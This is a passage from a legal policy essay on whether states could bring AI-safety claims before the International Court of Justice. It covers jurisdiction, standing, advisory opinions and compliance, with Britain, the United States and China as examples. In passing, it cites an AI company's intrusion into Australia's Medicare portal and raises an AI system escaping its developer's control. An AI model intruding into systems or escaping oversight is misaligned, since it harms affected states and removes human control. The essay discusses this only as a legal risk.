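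The Court applied similar reasoning in 2012, when it ruled on Belgium's demand that Senegal prosecute or extradite Hissène Habré, the former president of Chad, whom victims accused of torture. It held that all parties to the UN torture convention have a common interest in compliance, so Belgium could sue without showing that the breach had specially affected it. The Gambia relied on this ruling when it accused Myanmar of genocide against the Rohingya. Myanmar objected that The Gambia, a West African country, had suffered no harm itself, but the Court allowed the case to proceed in 2022.

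Those two judgments concern treaties, so they help only states that have joined the same treaty. The climate opinion extended the idea to customary law by holding that states owe the prevention duty, as it applies to greenhouse gases, to every other state (para 440). The Court reasoned that all states share an interest in protecting the atmosphere, the high seas and other global commons.

Whether a duty over AI would qualify depends on the danger it is meant to prevent. A duty to stop companies from breaking into a foreign government's computers looks like an ordinary duty to that government. An engineered epidemic or an AI system beyond human control would threaten every country, and no country could protect itself alone. That resembles climate change, but an AI model is not part of the global commons, so the Court's reasoning does not directly apply. A claimant would do better to rely on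 the importance of the rights at stake, as in *Barcelona Traction*, because a threat to lives everywhere is hard to describe as a matter between two governments.

The claimant may not need to argue that the duties are owed *erga omnes*, to all states. A global epidemic would injure nearly every state. Before one, a state could argue that the duties to notify and consult are owed to each country at risk, which for a frontier model may mean all of them. *Erga omnes* status would matter most to a government that wanted to complain about missing safety tests before any harm occurred but could not show that it was more exposed than others.

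### How a state consents to the ICJ

Standing to sue does not give a court jurisdiction over a state that has not consented to it. In the 1995 East Timor case, the ICJ accepted that states owe respect for self-determination to all other states, but held that this does not remove the need for consent.

States consent to the Court's jurisdiction in three main ways. Two states can make a special agreement to send a particular dispute to the Court. They can join a treaty with a clause that sends disputes about that treaty to the Court. Or a state can make a declaration under Article 36(2) of the Court's Statute, accepting jurisdiction in advance over legal disputes with any other state that has made one. A state can also consent after another state has sued it, as Albania did in *Corfu Channel*, but this is rare.

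For a claim based on customary law, an optional declaration would usually be the best route, because most treaty clauses cover only the treaty that contains them. Penny (2026), in *Compulsory in Name Only*, counted 74 states with declarations, fewer than 40% of the UN's members. Of these, 58 had at least one substantive reservation, which excludes a class of disputes from the Court's jurisdiction. Iceland became the 75th state with a declaration in February 2026, according to Karsu (2026), in *Iceland Recognizes ICJ's Compulsory Jurisdiction*.

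A state can defend itself with the claimant's reservations as well as its own. Poland, for example, excludes disputes about environmental protection. If it sued the United Kingdom over AI, it would have to argue that its claim was not about the environment while relying on a duty that courts have mostly developed in environmental cases. A state without a declaration cannot sue under another state's. Kenya withdrew its declaration in September 2021, so it could not sue on this basis if an AI-assisted attack shut down its hospitals.

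The table covers eleven states that host important AI developers, chip makers or suppliers to the chip industry. The British and Canadian entries follow the texts on the ICJ's website, *United Kingdom of Great Britain and Northern Ireland* (2017) and *Canada* (2023). The German entry follows the Bundestag's *Änderung der Erklärung über die Anerkennung der obligatorischen Zuständigkeit des Internationalen Gerichtshofs* (2025). The current status of the other states comes from the Dutch Treaty Database's *Statute of the International Court of Justice*.

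| State | Declaration in force? | Limits that matter most |
|---|---|---|
| United States | No, ended in 1986 | – |
| China | No, the People's Republic has never made one | – |
| United Kingdom | Yes, 2017 | Excludes present and former Commonwealth members and most nuclear weapons disputes; six months' notice |
| France | No, ended in 1974 | – |
| Canada | Yes, 2023 | Excludes Commonwealth members and matters within Canada's exclusive jurisdiction; six months' notice |
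| Japan | Yes, 2015 | Excludes disputes over the living resources of the sea |
| Germany | Yes, 2025 | Excludes military deployments abroad and military use of German territory; six months' notice |
| Netherlands | Yes, 2017 | Excludes only facts more than 100 years old when the case begins |
| South Korea | No | – |
| Israel | No, ended in 1985 | – |
| United Arab Emirates | No | – |

Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced chips, is not a UN member and in practice could neither sue nor be sued at the Court.

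The British, Canadian, Japanese and German declarations also require the claimant's own declaration to be at least twelve months old. This prevents a state from making a declaration and suing immediately, which lawyers call an ambush. Iran could make a narrow declaration in June 2023 and sue Canada the next day because Canada did not yet have such a rule.

The six-month notice requirement is more damaging. A claimant must tell the United Kingdom, Canada or Germany in writing that it intends to sue six months before it files. All three reserve the right to change their declarations with immediate effect, so they can use that time to exclude the claim. Penny concludes that Canada's acceptance of jurisdiction has become "compulsory in name only" and that the United Kingdom's probably has too. Poland also requires six months' notice, but changes to its declaration take effect only after six months,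 so a claimant that filed promptly once the notice period ended could bring its case before a change made in response to the notice applied.

The German government told parliament that the new clause would let it discuss legal disputes with other states before they reached court. Marquardt (2026), in *Necessitated Negotiations*, doubts that the change shows much commitment to international law, since Germany made it in response to a lawsuit from Nicaragua. Other governments have also limited or ended their acceptance of the Court's jurisdiction after being sued. France ended its declaration after Australia and New Zealand sued over its nuclear tests in the Pacific, and the United States ended its own after the Court accepted jurisdiction over an earlier case from Nicaragua. Japan added its exclusion for marine life after losing a case about whaling. A state that lost a case about AI might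 therefore refuse to accept the Court's jurisdiction over later ones.

### Treaties with a route to court

According to Völkerrechtsblog, data from the ICJ's 2022 yearbook suggest that about 17% of its contentious cases relied on an optional declaration for jurisdiction and 40% on a treaty clause. Most of the available treaty clauses are too narrow for AI cases. Under such a clause, a claimant must show that the other state breached the treaty, not just that it was careless. In *Pulp Mills*, for example, the ICJ refused to consider Argentina's complaints about noise and smells because the river treaty did not cover them.

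The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea has one of the strongest systems for settling disputes. Each party accepts some form of binding settlement, which is arbitration unless both sides have chosen the same court. Mauritius could not use Britain's optional declaration accepting the International Court of Justice's jurisdiction because it belonged to the Commonwealth, but in 2010 it took Britain to arbitration under the Convention over a marine reserve around the Chagos Islands. The tribunal found in 2015 that Britain had breached the Convention but refused to decide who owned the islands.

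An AI claim under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea would likewise have to concern the sea, as a claim over a cyberattack that wrecked an offshore platform might. The United States has not joined the Convention. China has joined but opted out of binding settlement for several kinds of dispute, including those about military activities.

The Genocide Convention lets states bring disputes to the ICJ without negotiating first, as Marquardt notes. But genocide requires an intent to destroy a group, so a government that was merely careless about AI would not have committed it, and a state breaches its duty to prevent genocide only if someone commits genocide. The United States accepts the Court's jurisdiction under the convention only case by case, and China rejects it. The United Arab Emirates also rejects it, so in May 2025 the Court removed Sudan's case against the country from its list.

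The Biological Weapons Convention would be more relevant to an engineered virus, and it requires each party to prevent people in its territory from making biological weapons, but it has no clause giving the ICJ jurisdiction. A state can complain to the UN Security Council, where the United States and China each have a veto.

A state might be able to sue the United States under the 1971 Montreal Convention, which requires states to try to prevent sabotage of aircraft and air navigation systems. Libya used the convention's jurisdiction clause to sue the United States and Britain after the Lockerbie bombing. If criminals used an American model to disable a foreign air traffic control system, the victim state might be able to use the same clause after seeking negotiation and arbitration. The clause would not help if the model caused the failure by accident, because the convention covers only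 intentional crimes. China has opted out of the clause.

A 1957 European convention lets its parties take almost any legal dispute with each other to the ICJ. The United Kingdom, Germany and the Netherlands have joined. Denmark, also a party, could therefore sue Britain over AI without giving six months' notice. But only about a dozen other European states have joined, and states outside the convention cannot use it.

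### The dispute must already exist

Even where two states have consented, the ICJ will hear a case only if they already had a dispute when the claimant filed. In April 2014 the Marshall Islands, where the United States had tested 67 nuclear weapons, filed claims against all nine nuclear-armed states for failing to pursue disarmament. Only Britain, India and Pakistan had declarations in force accepting the court's jurisdiction. The Marshall Islands asked the other six, including the United States and China, to consent, but none did.

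In October 2016 the Court dismissed the three remaining cases. It held that a dispute exists only if the respondent knew, or could not have been unaware, that the claimant positively opposed its views. The Marshall Islands had told a conference in Mexico that states with nuclear arsenals were failing to meet their legal obligations, but had not identified anything Britain in particular had done wrong. The judges in the British case split eight to eight, and the President's casting vote decided the case.

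BASIC's *UK revokes ICJ jurisdiction over its nuclear weapons* reports that the narrow vote led people to expect another attempt. Four months after the vote, Britain excluded nuclear weapons disputes from the ICJ's jurisdiction unless the four other nuclear powers recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty also took part. In *International Court of Justice*, Duncan (2017), the minister who announced the change to Parliament, referred to the Marshall Islands case.

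The Court has since been more lenient. The Gambia sent Myanmar a diplomatic note only a month before suing, and Myanmar did not reply. The Court held that Myanmar's silence, together with UN reports that had already described the allegations, helped show that a dispute existed.

A UN speech about the dangers of AI would not be enough to create a dispute. A claimant should send the government concerned a note naming the developer, the missing safeguard and the legal duty, and give it a chance to answer. Australia's public complaints about the Medicare intrusion probably did not create a dispute with the United States, because the prime minister directed them at OpenAI. The drawback is that a note also warns the other government that a lawsuit is coming, and even Japan, which does not require six months' notice, could respond by changing its declaration.

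### Absent states and the *Monetary Gold* rule

The Court will not decide a case if it would first have to rule on the legal position of a state that has not consented. The rule comes from a dispute over Albanian gold that German forces took from Rome in 1943. Britain wanted the gold as payment towards the damages Albania owed it for the Corfu Channel explosions. Italy claimed it as compensation for Albania's seizure of a bank in which Italy held shares. In 1954 the Court held that it could not decide Italy's claim without ruling on whether Albania had wronged Italy. Völkerrechtsblog quotes the Court as saying that Albania's interests would form "the very subject-matter" of the decision.

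The International Court of Justice can sometimes hear a case even when a state that took part in the events is not a party. In 1992 it let the Pacific island of Nauru sue Australia alone over phosphate mining that had ruined much of its land. Britain and New Zealand had shared responsibility for governing the island, but the Court could judge Australia's conduct without first judging theirs. In the East Timor case three years later, it refused to rule on Portugal's complaint about Australia's treaty with Indonesia, because it would have had to decide whether Indonesia was entitled to make the treaty.

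Most AI claims would resemble Nauru's. If a London company's model and an American model had both contributed to an epidemic, a court could examine whether Britain had supervised the company properly without ruling on any other state.

A claim against a supplier would be harder, even against the Netherlands, which is the easiest state in the table to sue because its declaration is the broadest. The Dutch company ASML makes machines that are needed to produce the most advanced chips. Another state could sue the Netherlands for allowing exports that helped a careless country train dangerous models. The *Monetary Gold* rule would probably block that claim if it depended on proving that the careless country had broken international law.

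Nicaragua's case against Germany may show how far this rule extends. Nicaragua sued in March 2024, alleging that Germany had breached its own duties under the Genocide Convention and other treaties by supplying weapons to Israel. Germany argues that the Court cannot decide this without Israel, which is not a party. It also argues that no dispute existed when Nicaragua filed, according to JURIST's *Germany denies breaching international obligations by supplying weapons to Israel* (2026). Nicaragua had sent Germany a diplomatic note four weeks before filing. The Court heard these objections from 7 to 10 September 2026.

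The University of Birmingham's *The indispensable party doctrine resurfaces in Nicaragua v Germany* argues that the comparison with Albania fails because Nicaragua is asking nothing of Israel. But it acknowledges that the Court may favour the wider version of the rule from the East Timor case. Völkerrechtsblog suggests that Germany's objection is questionable because states owe their duties under the Genocide Convention to all its other parties. The East Timor case weakens that argument, because the Court applied the rule there even though the right at stake was owed to everyone.

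The most important question for AI is whether a state can breach its own duty by ignoring a serious risk that its customer will do wrong, even if no court has ruled on the customer's conduct. If the Court rules that it can, claims against countries that supply chips or computing power would become much more realistic. GPIL's *Nicaragua v. Germany* gives the first half of 2027 as the expected date for a decision on the objections.

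### Joining someone else's case

A state that cannot sue may still be able to intervene. Under Article 62 of the Statute, it can ask to take part if the judgment may affect its legal interests. It does not need the parties' consent unless it wants to become a party itself. The Court has granted few of these requests, and a general interest in how the law develops is not enough. A state could make a stronger argument if its hospitals used the AI model in dispute and the judgment might determine what warnings it was entitled to receive.

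Article 63 gives every party to a treaty the right to intervene when the Court must interpret that treaty. More than thirty states used this right in Ukraine's case against Russia under the Genocide Convention. It would not apply to an AI claim based only on customary law. States can also intervene against a claimant, so the United States might ask to join a case against Britain to argue that no duty over AI exists.

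### A Pacific island state sues Britain, then the United States

Suppose a London company plans to publish the weights of a new model. The government's testers have found that the model can help a novice make a virus, but ministers have no power to stop the release and have not sought any. A Pacific island state wants the ICJ to order Britain to act.

Most of the region's small states could not bring the case, because Britain excludes disputes with current and former Commonwealth members. Vanuatu, which led the diplomatic campaign for the climate opinion, is a member, and so are Tuvalu, Fiji, Samoa and several others. The Marshall Islands is outside the Commonwealth and is the only small Pacific island state that the Dutch Treaty Database lists with a declaration. It made the declaration in 2013, so it also satisfies the twelve-month rule.

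The Marshall Islands would write to the British government, describe the test results and the missing safeguards, and say that it intended to sue. The letter would help prove that a dispute existed. Britain might respond by regulating the company, which would be the best outcome for the claimant, or it might exclude AI from its declaration, as it did with nuclear weapons.

The delay could defeat the purpose of the claim even if Britain did not change its declaration. The company might publish the weights in the first week, and the court could not then recall the copies. In an urgent case, the ICJ can order provisional measures, which are binding instructions to protect the parties' rights until it gives judgment. But the Marshall Islands could not request them until it filed its case, six months later.

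If the case did proceed, the *Monetary Gold* rule would not be a serious problem, because the Court would be examining only Britain's supervision of a company in London. The Marshall Islands would argue that Britain owed the duty to all states, or at least a warning to each state at risk. The judges would then have to decide whether customary law imposes any such duty for AI.

If the company were in San Francisco, the Marshall Islands would have the same argument for standing, but the United States has no declaration accepting the court's jurisdiction, and no treaty clause that would provide it covers an engineered virus. The Marshall Islands could ask the United States to consent, as it did in 2014. That year it also sued in an American federal court over nuclear disarmament, but an appeals court held in 2017 that federal courts could not decide the claim. The Marshall Islands would also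 have political reasons to hesitate, because the United States is responsible for its defence and provides much of its government's income.

A company in Shanghai would present nearly the same problem. China has made no optional declaration, and the law of the sea convention would help only if the harm reached the sea. To get a ruling on either country's duties without its consent, the Marshall Islands would need a UN body to ask for an advisory opinion.

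## Asking for an advisory opinion on AI

The UN General Assembly needs only a vote to ask the ICJ for an advisory opinion on what the law requires. The United States and China cannot block the request by withholding consent, as they can with lawsuits about their AI companies. The opinion would not be binding, but the judges would have to consider whether states owe each other a duty of care over AI. For a Pacific island state worried about models from San Francisco or Shanghai, such a request is the most practical way to get the Court's view.

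### Who may ask, and whether the Court must answer

Article 96 of the UN Charter lets the General Assembly or the Security Council request an opinion on "any legal question". The United States and China could probably veto a request about AI in the Council, so it would have to come from the Assembly, where each member has one vote and none has a veto.

In practice, the General Assembly has needed only a simple majority of the states voting for or against to request an advisory opinion, and abstentions do not count. Serbia's request about Kosovo's declaration of independence passed in 2008 with 77 votes in favour, 6 against and 74 abstentions, when the UN had 192 members. The Charter requires a two-thirds majority for "important questions", and opponents could try to have an AI request classed as one, but the Assembly would decide that by simple majority. A request on AI could pass if most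 of the roughly 87 states that accept a binding duty of due diligence in cyberspace supported it, though some of them might prefer to avoid a dispute with the United States.

The Assembly has also authorised other UN organs and most UN specialised agencies, including the World Health Organization (WHO), UNESCO and the International Telecommunication Union, to request advisory opinions. They may ask only about legal questions that arise within the scope of their activities. The Human Rights Council is not authorised to request advisory opinions.

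States could ask two other courts for an opinion without a UN vote. A few states could set up a body by treaty to put a question to ITLOS, as Antigua and Barbuda and Tuvalu did on climate change, but the treaty would have to relate to the purposes of the Convention on the Law of the Sea. Any member of the Organization of American States can, on its own, ask the Inter-American Court of Human Rights for an opinion. Costa Rica, for example, could ask what the right to life requires of a state with AI companies.

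Article 65 of the ICJ's Statute provides that the Court "may" give an opinion, so it can decline, but it has never used this discretion to refuse a request. When the General Assembly asked about nuclear weapons in 1994, several states urged the Court not to answer. The United Nations' summary, *Legality of the Threat or Use of Nuclear Weapons* (1996), lists their objections: the question was vague and abstract, an answer might harm disarmament talks, and the judges would have to make new law. The Court found that none of these was a "compelling reason" to refuse. The International Court of Justice's *Legality of the Threat or Use of Nuclear Weapons* (1996) also explains that the political motives behind a request do not affect the Court's jurisdiction.

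Opponents of an AI request would probably repeat all these objections and lose. They would have a better argument if the request concerned a particular dispute. In 1923 the ICJ's predecessor refused to advise on a dispute between Finland and Soviet Russia because Russia had not consented. The ICJ has read that precedent narrowly, but the United States could still invoke it if the question were about OpenAI's intrusion into the Australian Medicare portal rather than the duties of all states.

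The Court then collects written statements from governments and holds hearings. The climate opinion took 28 months, but the Court can move faster. On 19 December 2024 the Assembly asked "with the utmost urgency" for an opinion on Israel's obligations concerning aid and UN agencies in the Palestinian territories (United Nations, 2024), and the Court answered ten months later.

### How the Pacific students did it

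Palau announced in 2011 that it would seek an ICJ opinion on climate change, but the proposal never reached a vote. The successful campaign began in 2019 with 27 law students at the University of the South Pacific, according to the Toda Peace Institute's *ICJ Advisory Opinion on Climate Change*. They lobbied their own governments first and then looked for support outside the region, as Northeastern University School of Law's *UN General Assembly Adopts Resolution Endorsing Advisory Opinion on Climate Change* (2026) recounts. Vanuatu took up the idea and spent the next four years on the diplomacy. A core group of eighteen states, including Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Germany, worked out the text.

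Britain, France and Germany co-sponsored the draft of 1 March 2023, but the United States and China did not. International Intrigue's *UN brings climate change to the world court* reports that China did not reply when Vanuatu asked it to co-sponsor, and that the United States warned that going to court "will likely accentuate disagreements". Neither country opposed the request, however, and the Assembly adopted it by consensus on 29 March. Representatives of 96 states and 11 international organisations spoke at the hearings in December 2024, and the Court gave its opinion on 23 July 2025.

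Vanuatu's coalition did not ask whether any named country had broken the law, which made it easier for the largest emitters to stay quiet.

Sponsors of an AI request could not count on the lack of opposition that the climate request met in 2023. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes the diplomatic landscape of 2023 as radically different from today's. On 20 May 2026 the General Assembly voted 141 to 8, with 28 abstentions, for a resolution backing the climate opinion, according to Reuters' *UN backs world court climate opinion; U.S. among few to oppose* (2026). The United States, Russia, Saudi Arabia and Israel were among the eight, according to an update to United Nations University's *Request for an Advisory Opinion on the Obligations of States* (2024). China did not vote against the resolution. The United States would probably vote against a request on AI too, but the sponsors would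 need far fewer than 141 votes to overcome its opposition.

### The nuclear weapons opinion

The earlier campaign against nuclear weapons shows what can go wrong after a successful vote. The World Court Project, a coalition of legal, medical and peace groups, wanted the ICJ to declare the weapons illegal. It first worked through the WHO, whose assembly voted in May 1993 to ask the court whether their use in war would breach international law "in view of the health and environmental effects".

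The Court refused, by eleven votes to three, to answer the WHO's question. It reasoned in the United Nations' *Advisory Opinion of 8 July 1996* (1996) that the WHO may deal with the health effects of nuclear weapons, but that what it must do for the injured does not depend on whether an attack was lawful. The Court added that states had given the organisation powers over public health, and that questions about weapons and the use of force belonged to other parts of the UN. According to Judge Oda, the WHO's legal counsel had repeatedly warned that the organisation was not competent to ask the question.

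This decision would limit what any agency could ask about AI. The WHO could probably ask what its International Health Regulations require a government to report if a model has helped someone cause an outbreak, but probably not whether the government acted lawfully in letting a company release the model.

Before the Court's refusal, the campaigners had also turned to the General Assembly, which on 15 December 1994 asked the Court whether international law permits the threat or use of nuclear weapons "in any circumstance". The request passed by 78 votes to 43, with 38 abstentions, just short of a two-thirds majority. The United States, Russia, Britain and France voted against it. According to the International Court of Justice's overview of the case, *Legality of the Threat or Use of Nuclear Weapons*, the Court received 28 written statements, and 22 states took part in the hearings. The mayors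 of Hiroshima and Nagasaki spoke as part of Japan's delegation.

On 8 July 1996 the judges unanimously found that no rule specifically authorises nuclear weapons and, by eleven votes to three, that no rule comprehensively bans them. They split seven to seven on the most important point, and the President's casting vote decided it. The Court held that using nuclear weapons would "generally" be contrary to the law of armed conflict. But it could not say whether their use would be unlawful in an extreme case of self-defence, when a state's survival was at stake, which is the situation nuclear powers say they keep the weapons for.

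Peace and Health Blog's *Advisory opinion of the International Court of Justice on nuclear weapons* (2026) notes that only three of the seven dissenting judges wanted a complete ban, so the campaign had not been one vote short of one. Since 1961 the Assembly had repeatedly declared the use of nuclear weapons a crime against humanity, but the Court found states "profoundly divided" over whether their non-use since 1945 reflected a legal duty. The nuclear powers and their allies still relied on deterrence, and a large majority in the Assembly could not turn its view into customary law over their objection.

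Both sides claimed support from the result. *International Court of Justice and its 1996 advisory opinion*, a factsheet from the disarmament group Reaching Critical Will, presents it as a ruling that nuclear weapons are generally illegal, while the nuclear powers could point to the exception. The judges also held unanimously that states must negotiate nuclear disarmament in good faith and bring the talks to a conclusion. The Marshall Islands relied on this duty in its failed lawsuits of 2014. In 2017, 122 states voted for a treaty banning the weapons, but no nuclear-armed state has joined it.

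Twenty-nine years later, the Court also relied on one sentence of the opinion to extend the prevention duty to the climate, which the opinion's sponsors had not sought.

### Which precedent AI resembles

The politics of AI are closer to those of nuclear weapons than to those of climate change. Two rival powers lead in the technology, both regard it as vital to their security, and neither would want judges to restrict it. AI also has no near-universal treaty like the Paris Agreement. If the United States told the Court that no duty exists, the judges might find states too divided to establish one, as they did with nuclear weapons.

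The legal question could still be much closer to the one about climate change. In 1994 the Assembly asked whether states could ever use nuclear weapons, so the campaign behind the request could succeed fully only if the Court found a complete prohibition. A request on AI could ask how carefully states must supervise a dangerous but lawful activity. The Court could then recognise a duty to test models without ruling on whether anyone may build them. Excluding military uses, as the Assembly did for its scientific panel on AI, would also help by keeping the Court away from self-defence and national survival. But an intelligence agency can use the same model as a hospital, so the exclusion would not remove every security objection.

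### Two draft questions

A broad question could follow the climate request closely:

> What are the obligations of States under international law to prevent significant harm to other States, and to present and future generations, from the development and use of artificial intelligence outside armed conflict, and what are the legal consequences of a breach?

A narrow question might concern one danger:

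> Where a State knows, or ought to know, that an AI model developed in its territory could help a person cause an epidemic, does customary international law oblige it to ensure that the risk is assessed before the model's release, and to notify other States of any serious risk that remains?

The Court would almost certainly answer the broad question by finding some obligations, because human rights law and several treaties already apply to parts of the subject. It might add the general standard from the climate opinion, which the Lieber Institute quotes, that states must "employ all means reasonably available to them". But the judges could say all this without settling whether the prevention duty covers harm outside the environment. Governments would learn only that they have a general duty to be careful, and the United States could say that it already meets that duty.

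The narrow question would make that harder to avoid. If the Court answered yes, anyone could compare the answer with American or Chinese law and see what was missing. But the Court would also find it easier to answer no. The judges might find too little state practice on warning others about AI models, or decide that the criminal who releases the virus breaks the causal link between the model and the harm. A yes also would not help much with other dangers, such as an AI system that escapes its developer's control.

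The best request would probably combine the two by asking the broad question and adding "including any obligation to assess risks before training or release, to supervise private developers and to notify other States". If the judges thought custom did not yet require notification, they could reject that part and still recognise a duty to supervise. The introduction could also direct them to *Corfu Channel*, the right to life and the duty of due diligence, much as the climate request listed the rules the Assembly considered relevant.

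The worst question would copy the 1994 question on nuclear weapons by asking whether international law permits the development of AI that exceeds human abilities. In the nuclear opinion, the Court observed that states make weapons illegal by prohibiting them, and that a weapon can be lawful without specific authorisation. It would probably find no prohibition on superhuman AI either, and a developer could advertise that answer as permission. Careful drafting cannot completely remove this danger, because the Court can reformulate a question before answering it.

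### No campaign yet

As of December 2026, no government or organisation appears to have publicly proposed asking the ICJ or ITLOS for an advisory opinion on AI. United Nations University's *Referral of questions of international law to the ICJ* lists General Assembly requests on subjects including Kosovo, the climate and Israel's wall in the West Bank, but none on AI.

Proposals for using international law against dangerous AI have relied on means other than advisory opinions. For example, Opinio Juris' *Enforcing an AI Moratorium* (2025) suggests that a treaty limiting the computing power used for AI could borrow from the International Criminal Court, because the treaty would have to restrain companies and individual researchers as well as governments. States would first have to agree on that treaty. Druzin and colleagues argue that states already have a duty to regulate, and a campaign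 for an advisory opinion would need this kind of argument.

In 2026, the UN's work on AI has mostly involved gathering evidence and bringing governments together to talk. The resolution that created the scientific panel in August 2025 also set up a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, with meetings planned for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027. Neither the panel nor the Dialogue can rule authoritatively on what states owe one another, nor can the UN human rights office, which reported on AI in June.

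The Assembly has gone somewhat further on autonomous weapons. The UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025), a resolution of 1 December, affirms that international law applies to these weapons. The resolution does not cover a civilian model that helps someone make a virus. An advisory opinion could address that gap, and the judges could use the panel's findings as evidence. The Assembly appointed the panel's members even though the United States voted against them, which is also mildly encouraging for a campaign.

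### Whether to ask now

The best argument for asking soon is that the proceedings would produce some of the evidence that the case for a duty lacks. Hardly any government has said whether the prevention duty covers AI development. If the General Assembly requested an opinion, dozens of governments would have a reason to decide and to submit written statements, which could count as evidence of *opinio juris*. The United States and China would have to argue that they owe other countries no such duty, concede that they do, or stay silent while other states argued the point.

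The Pacific campaign took about six years from its start in a classroom to the Court's opinion. If an AI campaign began in early 2027 and took as long, the Court would answer in 2033, which might be far too late to affect how companies build the most dangerous systems.

The main danger is that the Court finds no duty. It might hold that custom requires states to prevent environmental harm but that states have not accepted a wider rule. The opinion would not bind anyone, but the home state of a careless developer, which can now say only that the law is unclear, would quote it in later disputes. The International Law Commission would also find it hard to propose the opposite. Human rights duties would survive, and states could still write a treaty, but they would lose the argument that a wider duty already binds the United States and China.

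Judges asked a broad question are fairly unlikely to answer with a flat no, given *Corfu Channel* and the right to life, and more likely to give a vague yes. But the evidence available to them should improve. The panel's first full report is due in 2027, the Commission may produce draft rules on due diligence, and governments may protest after further incidents like the one in Australia. An early request could also make governments defend fixed legal positions while they are still trying to negotiate common safety rules.

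Sponsors could start drafting and looking for votes now, since Vanuatu needed years for that part, and hold the vote soon after the panel reports. Waiting for the Commission as well would be a mistake, because it began work on prevention in 1978 and did not finish its articles on the subject until 2001.

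## Whether powerful states would obey

The United States and China could ignore whatever a court said about AI. Neither has accepted the ICJ's jurisdiction over a claim of this kind, an advisory opinion would not bind them, and both regard the technology as vital to their security. Sceptics can also argue that a breach might go unnoticed. Other countries can watch a whaling fleet or measure the fallout from a nuclear test, but a laboratory can train a dangerous model in secret, so fear of public criticism might not restrain it.

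### What happens when a state refuses

Under Article 94 of the UN Charter, every member undertakes to comply with the ICJ's decision in any case to which it is a party. If a state does not comply, the other party can go to the Security Council, which may recommend or order measures to give effect to the judgment. The Council doesn't have to act, and any of its five permanent members can veto a proposal. It has never used this power, according to *The World Court's Enforcement Dilemma* (Garay, Hathaway and Zhang, 2025). The Charter provides no equivalent procedure for advisory opinions.

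The Council has helped two states carry out a judgment they both accepted. In 1994 it sent observers to watch Libya withdraw from the Aouzou Strip, which the Court had awarded to Chad (Webb, *Patience and Perseverance*). No permanent member had a reason to object, but the United States or China would have an obvious one if the Court ruled against it over AI.

In 1986 the International Court of Justice held that the United States had broken international law by arming the contra rebels in Nicaragua, mining the country's harbours and attacking its ports and oil installations. The United States had stopped taking part in the case and rejected the judgment, and Congress approved another $100 million for the contras that year. When Nicaragua asked the Security Council to call for compliance, eleven members voted in favour and three abstained, but the United States vetoed the resolution. The General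 Assembly then called for compliance by 94 votes to 3, with no apparent effect. In 1991 a new Nicaraguan government, which wanted good relations with Washington, dropped the case before the Court had fixed compensation.

Even an American president who wants to obey the International Court of Justice may be unable to. In 2004 the court held that the United States had not told 51 Mexican prisoners, most of them on death row, that they could contact their consulate. It required American courts to review their convictions and sentences. President George W. Bush told state courts to comply, but Texas refused to reopen the murder case of José Medellín, one of the prisoners.

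In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), the US Supreme Court accepted that the ICJ's judgment bound the United States under international law. But it held by six votes to three that American courts could not enforce the judgment unless Congress made it domestic law, and that the president could not do this alone. The majority read Article 94 as a commitment by the political branches to act, not as an instruction to judges. Texas executed Medellín that August, despite a new ICJ order to prevent it. Oklahoma's governor, however, had commuted the death sentence of another prisoner covered by the judgment in 2004, citing the ICJ's ruling.

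If the ICJ ever required the United States to make AI companies test their models, a president could use any powers that existing statutes gave. If those were not enough, Congress would have to pass a law. Companies that opposed the ruling could therefore try to block compliance both in Congress and in the courts.

### France, Japan and the Chagos Islands

Other states have changed their conduct after resisting a court, although the law was never the only reason.

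In June 1973 the ICJ ordered France to avoid nuclear tests that dropped fallout on Australia or New Zealand, which had sued over its atmospheric tests in the Pacific. France did not appear in court, and it continued the tests that summer and the next. In 1974 it announced that it would move its testing underground after that summer's tests. The Court held that France's public statements were binding and that the two cases no longer had any purpose. France never tested in the atmosphere again, though it tested underground until 1996.

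The lawsuits were probably only part of the reason France moved to underground testing. The French announcement attributed the move to the stage that the weapons programme had reached, which suggests that France was technically ready to test underground. Pacific governments had also protested for years, and New Zealand had sent a frigate to the test area. The Court's clearest contribution was to hold that France was legally bound by its announcement.

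Japan's response to losing a case is harder to classify. In 2014 the Court held that Japan's whale hunt in the Antarctic did not qualify as scientific research under the whaling convention, and ordered Japan to revoke the permits. Japan cancelled the next season's hunt. In late 2015 it started a new programme with an annual quota of 333 minke whales, far below the old target of about 850 but above the 251 it had caught in the last season before the judgment. In 2019 it left the International Whaling Commission, stopped hunting in the Antarctic and resumed commercial whaling in its own waters.

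Webb counts this as non-compliance because of the new programme. That seems too harsh, since Japan did end the programme the Court had condemned. But the judgment does not fully explain why the Antarctic hunt stopped in 2019. Japanese people were eating much less whale meat than they once had, the expeditions needed subsidies, and the Commission had just rejected Japan's proposal to allow commercial whaling again.

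The Chagos Islands are the best test of whether powerful states obey an advisory opinion, because Britain and the United States have a military base there, on Diego Garcia. Britain separated the islands from Mauritius in 1965, before Mauritius became independent, and expelled as many as 2,000 people to make way for the base. In February 2019 the ICJ advised that Britain's administration of the islands was unlawful and must end as rapidly as possible. The General Assembly demanded that Britain withdraw within six months, but Britain ignored the deadline.

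Negotiations began in 2022. In May 2025 Britain signed a treaty that would give Mauritius sovereignty and let Britain lease back Diego Garcia for at least 99 years, for at least £120 million a year, according to ABC News' *What to know about the deal by Britain to surrender the Chagos* (2026). The opinion mattered because it had strengthened Mauritius's claim and made the base's legal position less secure. In 2021 an ITLOS chamber had relied on it in treating Mauritius as sovereign over the islands. But Britain also wanted to protect the base, and it signed only after obtaining American support.

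That support did not last. In January 2026 President Trump called the transfer "an act of GREAT STUPIDITY", and the British bill needed to ratify the treaty ran out of time in May. The Institute for Security Studies' *Has Mauritius Lost Its Agency in the Chagos Deal?* (2026) attributes the American reversal to disputes over Greenland and over Britain's refusal to let the base support offensive operations against Iran. In September Britain's defence secretary said the deal could not proceed without American support. allAfrica's *Navin Ramgoolam et Andy Burnham visent une feuille de route d'ici décembre* (2026) reports that the British and Mauritian prime ministers agreed early in November to draw up a joint plan by December. The treaty was still unratified then, according to The Rio Times' *Mauritius and UK Set Year-End Chagos Plan* (2026).

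All three governments made concessions but kept most of what they valued. France kept its nuclear weapons, Japan kept a whaling industry, and Britain negotiated to keep the base. If that pattern holds, the United States and China would be more likely to obey a ruling that required safety tests than one that required them to stop building powerful models.

### How often states comply

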